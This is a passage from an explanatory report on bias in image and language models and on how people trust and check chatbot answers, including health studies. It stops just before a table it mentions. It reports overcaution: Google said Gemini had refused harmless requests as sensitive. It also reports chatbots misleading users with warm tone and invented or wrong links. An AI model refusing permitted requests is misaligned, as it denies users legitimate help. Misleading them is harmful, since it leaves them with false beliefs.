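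All of these baselines are defensible, so a tester should say which one they used and why. If they call a model "biased" without naming a baseline, readers can't tell which one they mean.

### Image models in use in 2026

According to Gupta and Brown, Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion depicted occupations according to historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. The same year, Luccioni and colleagues found that men and white people dominated images of 150 occupations. Companies have since replaced those models, and their successors are not all biased in the same direction.

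In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in January 2026. Each model received each of four prompts 400 times. The prompts asked for a photorealistic human and gave no further description. The table shows the share of images that DeepFace labelled as men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
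|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Pooling the two models gives 61.5 percent women, which looks fairly balanced but doesn't describe either model. GPT Image 1.5 almost never drew women when prompted with "a human being" but favoured them when prompted with "someone", so testing only one of these wordings would be misleading.

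The models gave similar results on race, with DeepFace labelling about 96 percent of the people as white. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. These labels are crude, and a separate measurement found that the people in Gemini's images had darker and more varied skin than those in GPT's, perhaps partly because of warm-toned make-up. Even so, 96 percent is well above the white share of the world or US population.

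Counting how many people from each group appear in generated images doesn't show how those people are portrayed. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. None of their prompts mentioned looks, but most named a race or nationality, a sex and a job, so counting who appeared would have revealed few problems. They asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of photographs of real people and a sample of the generated faces on a seven-point scale. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images scored between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

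Alvero and colleagues also scored all the faces with software trained on human ratings. On both main measures, all 27 generators made faces requested as white more attractive than faces requested as Black or Nigerian. The software might favour white faces, so they ran it on photographs as well. On one measure, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated images, so the software cannot account for all of the gap in generated images.

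The software was less reliable for comparing old models with new ones. Its scores showed the gap between generated and real faces shrinking in successive versions of Midjourney, but human ratings showed it growing. Alvero and colleagues suggest that software trained on photographs may not detect what people find appealing in newer synthetic faces. Testers who rely on an automatic score should recheck it against human judgements whenever the models change.

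### Skews in the training pictures and captions

An image model learns from pictures that people chose to take, publish and describe, and those choices can skew its training data. Age is a good test of this because, unlike beauty, it has a correct value. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) used the US census as a baseline, which shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. The study examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men on Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube.

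The pattern also held for celebrities whose birth dates are public, which suggests that viewers weren't simply misjudging women's ages. On the film site IMDb, the women in the pictures were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The comparison with real jobs is less precise because the census figures give age and sex together only for whole industries. In production and service work, women were older than men in every census year studied, while Google's images showed the men as older.

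The same skew turned up in generated text. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The résumés for women described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience than those for men. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and age raised men's marks more than women's. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

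These differences are small for any one applicant. ChatGPT was also scoring résumés it had written itself, so the results may not predict how it would score real ones. The match between the web and the model suggests that training data is a cause, but proving this would require comparing the model with one trained on balanced data.

Captions can add their own skew. People often mention a characteristic only when it seems unusual, so they may caption a white male doctor "a doctor" and a Black woman "a Black female doctor". A model trained on such captions will tend to link the plain word "doctor" to white men, even if the collection includes many other doctors. Balestrio describes related evidence from Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, tended to label white and male faces "person" and to mention race or gender for others. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues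 (2025), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, cite a study of COCO, a collection of captioned pictures, which found racial slurs in the captions and a skew towards light-skinned people.

### Models that settle on the typical case

If 78 percent of the training pictures of programmers showed men, a generator that reproduced this mix would have an amplification ratio of 1 against its training data. One that always drew the most likely programmer would draw only men. Its output would be 50 points from an even split, compared with 28 for the training data, giving a ratio of 50/28, or 1.8. A model can therefore exaggerate a skew without any further bias in the data.

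The same problem occurs in text when researchers or companies use a language model to stand in for survey participants. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. The researchers told the models to answer as a member of one of 16 groups, such as Black women, baby boomers or people with impaired vision. The questions included what life is like for that group and what the speaker thinks about immigration. For each group, every question received 100 answers from each model and 100 from people who belonged to the group.

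On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than the people's. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. When asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. One human participant wrote about using both "he" and "they", and another about who other people think "qualifies" as non-binary.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model that predicted its training text perfectly would also reproduce its variety. Flattening also depends on how a system picks its output and on later training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially flat, which Wang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's tuning. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense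 before its answers became as varied in meaning as the people's.

### Descriptions written by outsiders

A model may also learn about a group mainly from people outside it. Web text rarely states the writer's identity, so a passage that mentions blind people may well come from someone who can see. Wang and colleagues tested for this by asking some participants to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they did not belong to. They then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the first set or the second.

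On the question about daily life, the researchers made 24 comparisons for each group, using six measures of similarity and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, it focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The greater similarity to outsiders did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

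Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants. This fits the explanation, because text is more often published with its writer's name than with a label for the writer's group. However, the models tested are old, and Wang and colleagues limit their argument to models trained in the usual way on web text.

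The study used the group's own answers as its standard but measured resemblance by computer. It did not ask blind participants whether GPT-4's answer offended them or seemed true. To find that out, a tester would have to show the outputs to the people they describe, ask what the outputs get wrong, and report disagreements instead of averaging them, since an average would again hide the differences within the group.

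Places can also depend on outsiders for how they are portrayed. Between March and May 2025, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026, *The silicon gaze*) asked GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The model had to pick one. For each of the 311 qualities they tested, ranking 197 countries and territories took 38,612 questions, because every pair appeared in both orders. A country gained a point if it won both times, lost a point if it lost both times, and otherwise kept the same score.

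France ranked first for art and bread, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low on both. In the ranking for "smarter" people, every high-income country was in the top group and most African countries were in the lowest. These questions have no correct answers, so the test cannot give an error rate. But the model repeated its choice 97 percent of the time, so its choices were not random.

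Kerche and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rankings. English-language sources cover some places more than others, and the model picks up phrases that often occur together. It may also replace a vague quality with something that international bodies have already counted, such as Michelin stars, and so rank food everywhere using a guide that covers only some places. The researchers inferred these explanations from the rankings because they could not inspect the model. Forcing the model to choose hides the caution that users normally see. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world in an ordinary chat, it listed several criteria, although its examples were all high-income countries and mostly Western.

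Their questions were all in English, and stereotypes seem to change with the language. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories that 23 language models wrote in ten languages. The harmful associations were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and involved groups that face prejudice there. A test translated from English could therefore miss the stereotypes that matter most to local users.

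Open-ended stories are also useful because many older tests have become too easy. Those tests have a model recognise a stereotype or complete a set sentence, and recent models have learned to avoid the obvious mistakes. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests on ten leading models. Almost every model scored close to zero on two of the tests, and which models came out as most biased depended on the test. A buyer should choose a test that resembles the planned use, since a good score on a different one may not carry over.

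### What later tuning adds

Developers can create new skews when they adjust a model after its first training. Many tune image models towards pictures that users like, and use software to select attractive training pictures. Alvero and colleagues cite research showing that one such program rates images of some demographic groups as higher quality than images of other groups. This may help explain the pattern they found in generated faces, but companies change their data, filters and tuning together, so outsiders cannot separate the effects.

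Tuning can also reverse a skew. Hammad and Sowah (2025) expected DALL-E to favour men, but their small study, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that it favoured women. They noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before the image model received them, and suggested this as the cause. If a company rewrites prompts, a test of its app measures the model and the rewriting together.

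*Prompting Away Stereotypes* (2025) shows how much a change of prompt can alter the results. When asked for software engineers, Google's Imagen 4.0 drew no women with an ordinary prompt and 90 percent women with a prompt meant to reduce stereotypes. The same change took its chief executives from all white to none white, and Grok-2's from all men to all women. Each figure comes from only about ten images, so the exact percentages mean little, but chance cannot explain a change from none to nearly all. A tester who counted only the original stereotype would record these results as complete successes and miss the new imbalance.

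### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. About three weeks later, it stopped the app from generating pictures of people. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that the app had produced racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and had included people who were not white when asked for the Founding Fathers of the United States. Gizmodo (2024) described images of Black Vikings and apparent refusals to draw white people.

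Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature so that someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog would see people of various ethnicities. This tried to correct the kind of default that researchers had found in earlier models. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

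Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked, but a general instruction to vary people's ethnicity could go wrong when a prompt only implies who should appear. Unlike "a white veterinarian", the prompt "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't state the person's ethnicity, which has to be inferred from history. A system that checks only for stated characteristics will therefore vary the soldier's ethnicity as it would the dog walker's.

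Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often downplayed or ignored white people. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw an imperfect but good-faith attempt to show variety. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. No one can determine Google's motive from the pictures, but both sides could agree that the pictures were wrong, and a test with historical prompts would have caught the errors before release.

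### Varied and accurate pictures

For many everyday requests, the same change would make images both more varied and more accurate. For example, SDXL drew women in 3 percent of its images of programmers, and raising this to 22 percent, their share of the programming workforce, would do both. Going from 22 to 50 percent would make the images more varied but less accurate, and whether that is an improvement depends on the baseline used. In images of a historical subject, any added variety may be an error.

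*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested two methods of increasing diversity in generated pictures of historical events. They lowered the accuracy of the people shown by an average of 11.03 percent. Adding facts about the event to the prompt recovered much of the loss, which suggests that diversity and accuracy conflicted partly because information was missing.

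A test can score the two kinds of failure separately. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, wrote 60 prompts, of which 20 left the people open, such as "farmer", and 40 implied a sex or a race, such as "pope". They used two measures:

- Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture. If a model draws both male and female popes, one of the two sexes is wrong and its precision is 1/2.
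- Recall is the share of the groups that belong in the picture that the model actually shows. If it draws only male farmers, its recall for sex is 1/2.

Most of the models tested had high precision but low recall, meaning they rarely added people who did not belong but showed too narrow a range. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall, but it more often added people who did not belong, the kind of error that had embarrassed Google. The best results came from having a language model decide which characteristics the prompt left open and add suitable ones to it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this improved both precision and recall, so greater variety did not have to reduce accuracy.

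However, the scores depend on which outputs are counted as correct. Friedrich and colleagues count a female president of the United States as an error because there has never been one. That is right for a history book but not for an illustration in a novel set in 2050, and the prompt doesn't show which the user wants.

Some people also object to variety that seems added for its own sake. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), many participants worried that diversity would conflict with the facts, but one welcomed a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus because "that's just how it is". The paper argues that context matters more than a strict choice between diversity and fact. In its suffragette example, an additional image showed other parts of the movement's history without hiding the racism within the movement.

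## Measuring how far people trust and check what they are told

Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she doesn't trust chatbots. That evening she asks one about her liver test result, an ALT of 36, which her laboratory counts as high for a woman. The chatbot replies that the limit is 40, and she stops worrying without opening the linked page or looking at the range printed on her report. The poll would count her as a sceptic, although she believed a misleading answer.

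Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring stated trust, belief and behaviour separately. Stated trust is what people say about AI in general. Belief is how likely they think it is that a particular answer is right. Behaviour is what they do next, such as opening a source, asking a doctor or acting on the answer.

### High use and low stated trust

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, though the question's wording had changed. About a quarter used them every day, and 42 percent used them to search for information. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries above search results.

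Pew asked another 3,488 adults about health in June. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 20 percent to understand laboratory results and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who used chatbots for health, 47 percent found the information extremely or very helpful and 48 percent found it somewhat helpful.

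In a Pew survey published in April 2026, only 18 percent rated health chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient, Healthcare Dive reports. By comparison, 65 percent of people who get health information from doctors and other providers rate that information extremely or very accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. The figure for social media was 7 percent.

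These figures conflict less than they seem to. A person can think a chatbot is usually but not always right, and still use it because it is free and available at any hour. Even among adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI, 21 percent use chatbots for health. In the February survey, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. But many concerns about AI may have little to do with accuracy, and someone who fears for their job may still believe what a chatbot tells them about a blood test.

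Online posts are an even looser measure of trust. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) classified 230,576 Reddit posts and found that trust modestly outweighed distrust. One of their examples of trust came from someone who loved having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if to a medieval noble. The post shows that this person enjoyed the answers, but not whether they believed or checked them.

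### Why surveys alone cannot show overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an output with less checking than its reliability calls for. To measure it, researchers need to know how reliable the answers were and what people did with them, which opinion surveys don't measure. Two people might both rate their trust in AI at 4 out of 5, but that level of trust could be sensible for someone asking about film casts and dangerous for someone asking about drug doses.

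People's reports of their own searching are also unreliable. In a field experiment described below, software hid AI Overviews from some users for two weeks. More than 95 percent of those users later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The figure of 60 percent who read AI summaries therefore depends on people remembering something that many of them barely notice.

A survey cannot test whether people are right to feel confident that they can spot a wrong answer. To test that, researchers have to show them true and false answers and see which ones they believe.

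### How fewer errors could lead to more false beliefs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe an "accuracy paradox", in which making a model more accurate encourages blind trust and weakens the checks that would have caught its remaining errors. They argue that regulators should not rely on accuracy alone.

Whether the paradox leaves people with more false beliefs is a matter of arithmetic. Call a wrong answer that someone accepts without checking a believed error. Then

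believed errors = number of answers × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted unchecked

All the numbers in the table are invented. They are based on three simplifying assumptions: people accept right and wrong answers equally often, check every answer they don't accept, and always catch the error when they check a wrong one.

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, use doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
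| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Accepted unchecked | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Believed errors | 40 | 45 | 90 |
| Believed errors as a share of answers | 4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Answers checked | 800 | 100 | 200 |

The newer model makes a quarter as many errors, but the number its users believe rises slightly, from 40 to 45, because the share of answers they accept without checking has risen from 20 to 90 percent. If that share had risen only to 80 percent, the number of believed errors would have stayed at 40. If users of the newer model also ask twice as many questions, the number of believed errors doubles to 90.

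This effect has a limit, since nobody can accept more than 100 percent of answers. Once the newer model's error rate falls below 4 percent, its users must believe fewer errors per answer than before, even if they never check anything. After that, only growth in use could raise the total. Some of the extra questions will also replace searches or conversations that would have produced errors, so not all of the added 45 are additional harm.

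The people in the example may be behaving reasonably. Of the answers they accept unchecked, 20 percent were wrong with the older model and 5 percent are wrong with the newer one, so more trust is justified. They also make 700 fewer checks per 1,000 answers. If a check takes a minute, they save almost 12 hours but believe five more wrong answers. The time saved easily justifies those extra errors if the questions are about film trivia, but not if they are about drug doses.

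The result depends heavily on the assumption that people accept right and wrong answers equally often. If users of the newer model accepted about 90 percent of all answers but only half of the wrong ones, they would believe 25 errors, fewer than the 40 with the older model. Researchers therefore need to measure how often people accept wrong answers, as well as how often they check, and find out whether anything about those wrong answers makes people suspicious.

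### What makes a wrong answer convincing

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational tone makes people believe false information. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received an answer containing false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants who got the more conversational answer found it more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that this held even for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

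Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A chatty answer that addresses the exact question seems less mechanical, so people are less inclined to discount it.

The experiment also varied whether participants could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. Trust fell only among participants who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not lower it.

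Participants who clicked the button may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't, which makes the benefit of optional checking hard to isolate. The button was also on the screen, whereas people at home have to find a source themselves. Every participant received false information, so the result shows that tone can make people believe something false, but not whether it makes them worse at telling true from false. A friendly tone might make true answers more believable by the same amount.

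Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, likewise found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. Participants could check facts, but whether they did depended on their characteristics, with some always checking and others never doing so.

An average can hide how unevenly people check answers. If 100 people each receive ten wrong answers over a year and check half of them, each person ends up with five false beliefs. If 50 people check everything and the other 50 check nothing, the total number of false beliefs is the same, but 50 people believe all ten errors and the rest believe none. Readers told only that people checked 50 percent of answers can't tell which of these happened.

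Wording and length matter as well as warmth. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. They looked at two differences:

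- The calibration gap concerns the overall level of confidence. If people give a set of answers an average 80 percent chance of being right and only 60 percent are right, they are overconfident by 20 points (invented numbers).
- The discrimination gap concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. Someone who can't tell them apart will be more confident in the right one only half the time, while someone with perfect discrimination always will be.

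People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A language model can write fluently at length about anything, so length is a weaker sign of knowledge than it would be from a colleague, who would soon run out of things to say on an unfamiliar subject.

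Steyvers and colleagues then tried explanations worded with different degrees of certainty, and selected the one that matched the model's confidence for each question. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's estimates were generally still less well calibrated than the models' own. Much of the misplaced belief therefore came from how the models worded their answers, since they already contained the information needed to express doubt. Matching wording to confidence would not work for a myth that a model has learned with high confidence.

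Links are another sign of reliability that can mislead. In focus groups at Penn State, people who used ChatGPT to search for information said they were sceptical of the results because, unlike Google and Wikipedia, it gave no references. Chatbots now often provide them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment, with a sample representative of the US population, in which reference links increased trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Unless readers open a link, it can't protect them from errors, and it makes the answer look as if somebody has already checked it.

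### Whether people open the sources

Laboratory participants know they are being studied and may be more careful than usual, or less careful because nothing is at stake. To observe ordinary searches, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026.

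The extension randomly assigned people to groups. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A smaller group went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, every time they searched. The first two groups made 70,132 searches, about 42 percent of which triggered an Overview.

| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
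|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38 percent (the drop of 0.23 divided by 0.61). In a revised analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 percent. The two groups behaved almost alike on searches that did not trigger an Overview, so the extension itself did not change how people clicked. The effect appeared only when the Overview was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80 percent of the time, though Overviews lower down may accompany different kinds of question.

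The experiment is strong evidence that Overviews stop people from visiting websites, but weaker evidence about whether people check what they read. Without a summary, people must often open a page to get any answer, so many of the extra clicks in the second group were to find an answer rather than to check one. Li and Aral found that participants with more trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. People can also check without clicking, by reading the other results or asking a pharmacist, and simple facts such as the capital of France don't need to be confirmed on several websites.

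Users could have opened an Overview's sources in at most 28 percent of searches with an Overview, because in the other 72 percent they opened no outside website from the results page. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews drew only about 8 percent of all clicks. If this means 8 percent of clicks to outside websites, users clicked those links between three and ten times per 100 Overviews, depending on whether the 8 percent covers all searches or only those with an Overview. Few readers would therefore be able to notice the 11 percent of claims that, according to Xu and colleagues, the cited pages did not support.

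Participants' stated trust in AI did not reliably predict how much Overviews reduced their clicking. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.27 per search among those who gave a 4 or 5 and by 0.19 among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Even people who reported little trust in AI clicked much less when a summary was available. Comfort with AI tools was a better predictor, with a reduction of 0.28 clicks among people who were more comfortable and 0.15 among those who were less so.

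Removing the Overviews for two weeks did not change people's stated trust in AI information, their satisfaction with Google, or how easily they felt they found things. This is some evidence against a quick version of the "trust trap" that Bailey (2025) describes in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, in which people who rely on fast, authoritative answers become less willing to question them. But Bailey expects this change to take longer, and two weeks without summaries can't rule that out. The participants were also paid volunteers at their desks, so people searching on a phone may behave differently.

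### Trusting too little

Rejecting a correct answer is also a mistake. If a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time and a user ignores half of its answers at random, the user avoids 25 errors in every 1,000 answers but also rejects 475 correct ones. In a study that gives people only false answers, this user would appear careful, because the study doesn't measure how often people reject correct answers.

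There is evidence that people are wary of AI. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. Many of the people Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode left the study early or installed other software to get around it, and those who stayed were clearly less satisfied than the other groups. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested trust more directly by asking people to judge fallacies in comments that were labelled as written by a human, by AI or by both, or had no label. Average trust was 3.69 for the human label and 2.93 for the AI label.

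But comments with no label scored 2.83, about the same as those labelled as AI. This suggests that the human label made people more trusting, rather than the AI label making them more suspicious. The label did not make an argument any sounder, so the extra trust in the human writer was no more justified than too much trust in a chatbot would be. A general reluctance to trust AI also doesn't protect people very well if a warm tone or links can overcome it.

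### Learning from mistakes

People might learn from experience how far to trust AI. In the Reddit posts, personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting AI, and the balance between trust and distrust shifted around the release of major models. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a film will probably be more careful when they next ask about films.

This only works when people find out that an answer was wrong. They find out quickly if code doesn't run or a restaurant is closed. The woman with the ALT of 36 may not learn of the error for years, and if she falls ill, she may not connect it with the chatbot. In the meantime she would count the answer as helpful. The 95 percent of health users who told Pew that chatbots were at least somewhat helpful include anyone in her position, so the figure is evidence that people value the service but not that it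 informed them correctly.

People who never check answers have the fewest chances to learn about a model's errors, and better models will make those chances rarer. If 20 percent of answers are wrong, someone who checks one in ten will find an error after about 50 questions on average, compared with about 200 if 5 percent are wrong.

Help from an AI doesn't necessarily teach people to judge information for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill in recognising it.

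### When the alternative is worse

Relying on an imperfect answer can be reasonable when the alternative is a worse answer or none. In a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults, 27 percent of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14 percent said they had been unable to pay (HealthDay, 2026). In Pew's June survey, 18 percent of all adults used chatbots for health information that they felt uncomfortable talking about.

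For someone who can't afford a doctor, a chatbot's error rate of 5 percent has to be compared with what they would have done instead, such as searching the web, asking a relative or waiting. The chatbot can be the better option even if a doctor would have done much better, but that depends on the question. A person choosing between a chatbot and nothing may be wise to follow its advice on treating a mild burn, but not to skip going to an emergency department because of it.

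But most users aren't making that choice. More than half of the people in the Gallup survey who used AI for health did so to supplement medical care, before or after seeing a doctor. A doctor may catch an error that a patient brings to the appointment, which is a form of checking that wouldn't appear in a record of the patient's clicks. Patients who decide not to make an appointment don't get that check.

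### Finding out whether believed errors are increasing

The invented numbers show that better models could leave people with more false beliefs, but we would need real data to know whether this has happened. Pew has measured growth in use, audits have measured error rates, and experiments have shown what makes people accept wrong answers. Because these results come from different people, questions and models, multiplying them together wouldn't give a figure that describes any real group of people.

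A study that could settle the matter would follow what a representative group of people ask AI systems in daily life, with their consent, and have experts grade a random sample of the answers. The next day, it would ask the participants what they now believed and what they had done to check, including anything they did away from the screen. Repeating this every year would give all the terms in the equation:

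- the number of questions people ask
- the share of answers that are wrong
- the share of wrong answers that people still believe, with or without a check
- the share of right answers that they reject
- how much it would matter if they acted on each error

The researchers would also need a comparison group that answers similar questions without AI. Otherwise they could show that people believed more errors than before, but not whether AI had left them worse informed than they would have been without it. Asking people about their checking might make them check more, so some participants should get the follow-up questions only once.

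Such a study becomes harder as models improve, because it relies on errors that occur naturally, and these become rarer. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 80 to 90 percent, researchers would need about 200 independent wrong answers in each year they compare. To find that many, they would have to grade 1,000 answers a year at an error rate of 20 percent, 4,000 at 5 percent, and 20,000 at 1 percent. Planting false answers would take less work, but it would be hard to justify when people are asking about their own health, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

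## Assessing harm to people who act on a wrong answer

The woman with the ALT of 36 stopped worrying when a chatbot told her that the limit was 40. Suppose that two years later her doctors find advanced liver disease. It is tempting to blame the chatbot, but four things must be true before anyone can attribute the harm to its answer:

1. The answer was wrong, or left out something she needed to know.
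2. She relied on it.
3. Without it, she would have acted differently, for example by ringing her doctor.
4. Acting differently would have left her better off.

A copy of the conversation and the laboratory's reference range would settle the first point. The last two are harder to settle because they concern events that never happened. A web search might have led her to the same limit for men on a hospital's website. If she had rung her doctor, the doctor might have suggested repeating the test in a year, or the disease might already have been untreatable.

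Researchers can measure a chatbot's average effect by giving it to a random half of a large group and comparing outcomes between the two halves. The half without the chatbot shows what would have happened otherwise. This method can't identify which individuals the chatbot harmed, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared without it.

Audits of health and voting answers test only the first condition. Court decisions about invented citations come closest to establishing all four.

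### Health answers scored by experts

In February 2025, researchers collected 250 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Their study appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30 percent of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20 percent were highly problematic.

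The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation and worded their prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the result, so it does not mean that half of everyday health answers are dangerous. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, so a tester who asks only closed questions could miss most of the worst advice.

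A small audit of newer chatbots found fewer problems. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but the reviewers judged none potentially harmful. A chatbot has fewer chances to endanger someone when it answers questions about a wrist injury than about cancer, so comparing the two audits doesn't show how much the technology has improved.

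Agnoli and colleagues tested Google's AI Overviews in September 2026 with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had written a separate marking scheme for each question, with points for what a good answer should include and penalties for what it should avoid. For example, answers earned 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and lost 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The AI model GPT-4.1 marked the answers and agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with one another.

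The Overviews earned 38.2 percent of the available points. Most of the points they lost for accuracy were for missing content rather than false statements. Some of these losses may be due to the Overviews' length, because the physicians wrote their scoring schemes for slightly longer chatbot answers.

Two other results are more relevant to possible harm. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the marking scheme listed a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these Overviews, 22.2 percent made at least one such claim. When a question described a possible emergency, where bad advice can do the most harm, the Overview urged care quickly enough 94.9 percent of the time, but about 21 of the 413 emergency questions did not get a suitable warning.

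None of these researchers observed anyone reading the answers. A frightened parent might call an ambulance regardless of the advice in the Overview, and a patient might ask a pharmacist before changing a dose.

### Good models, poor results for their users

A randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did include users. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to act out at home. One scenario described a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

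One group of participants used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The table shows that the information was lost in two stages.

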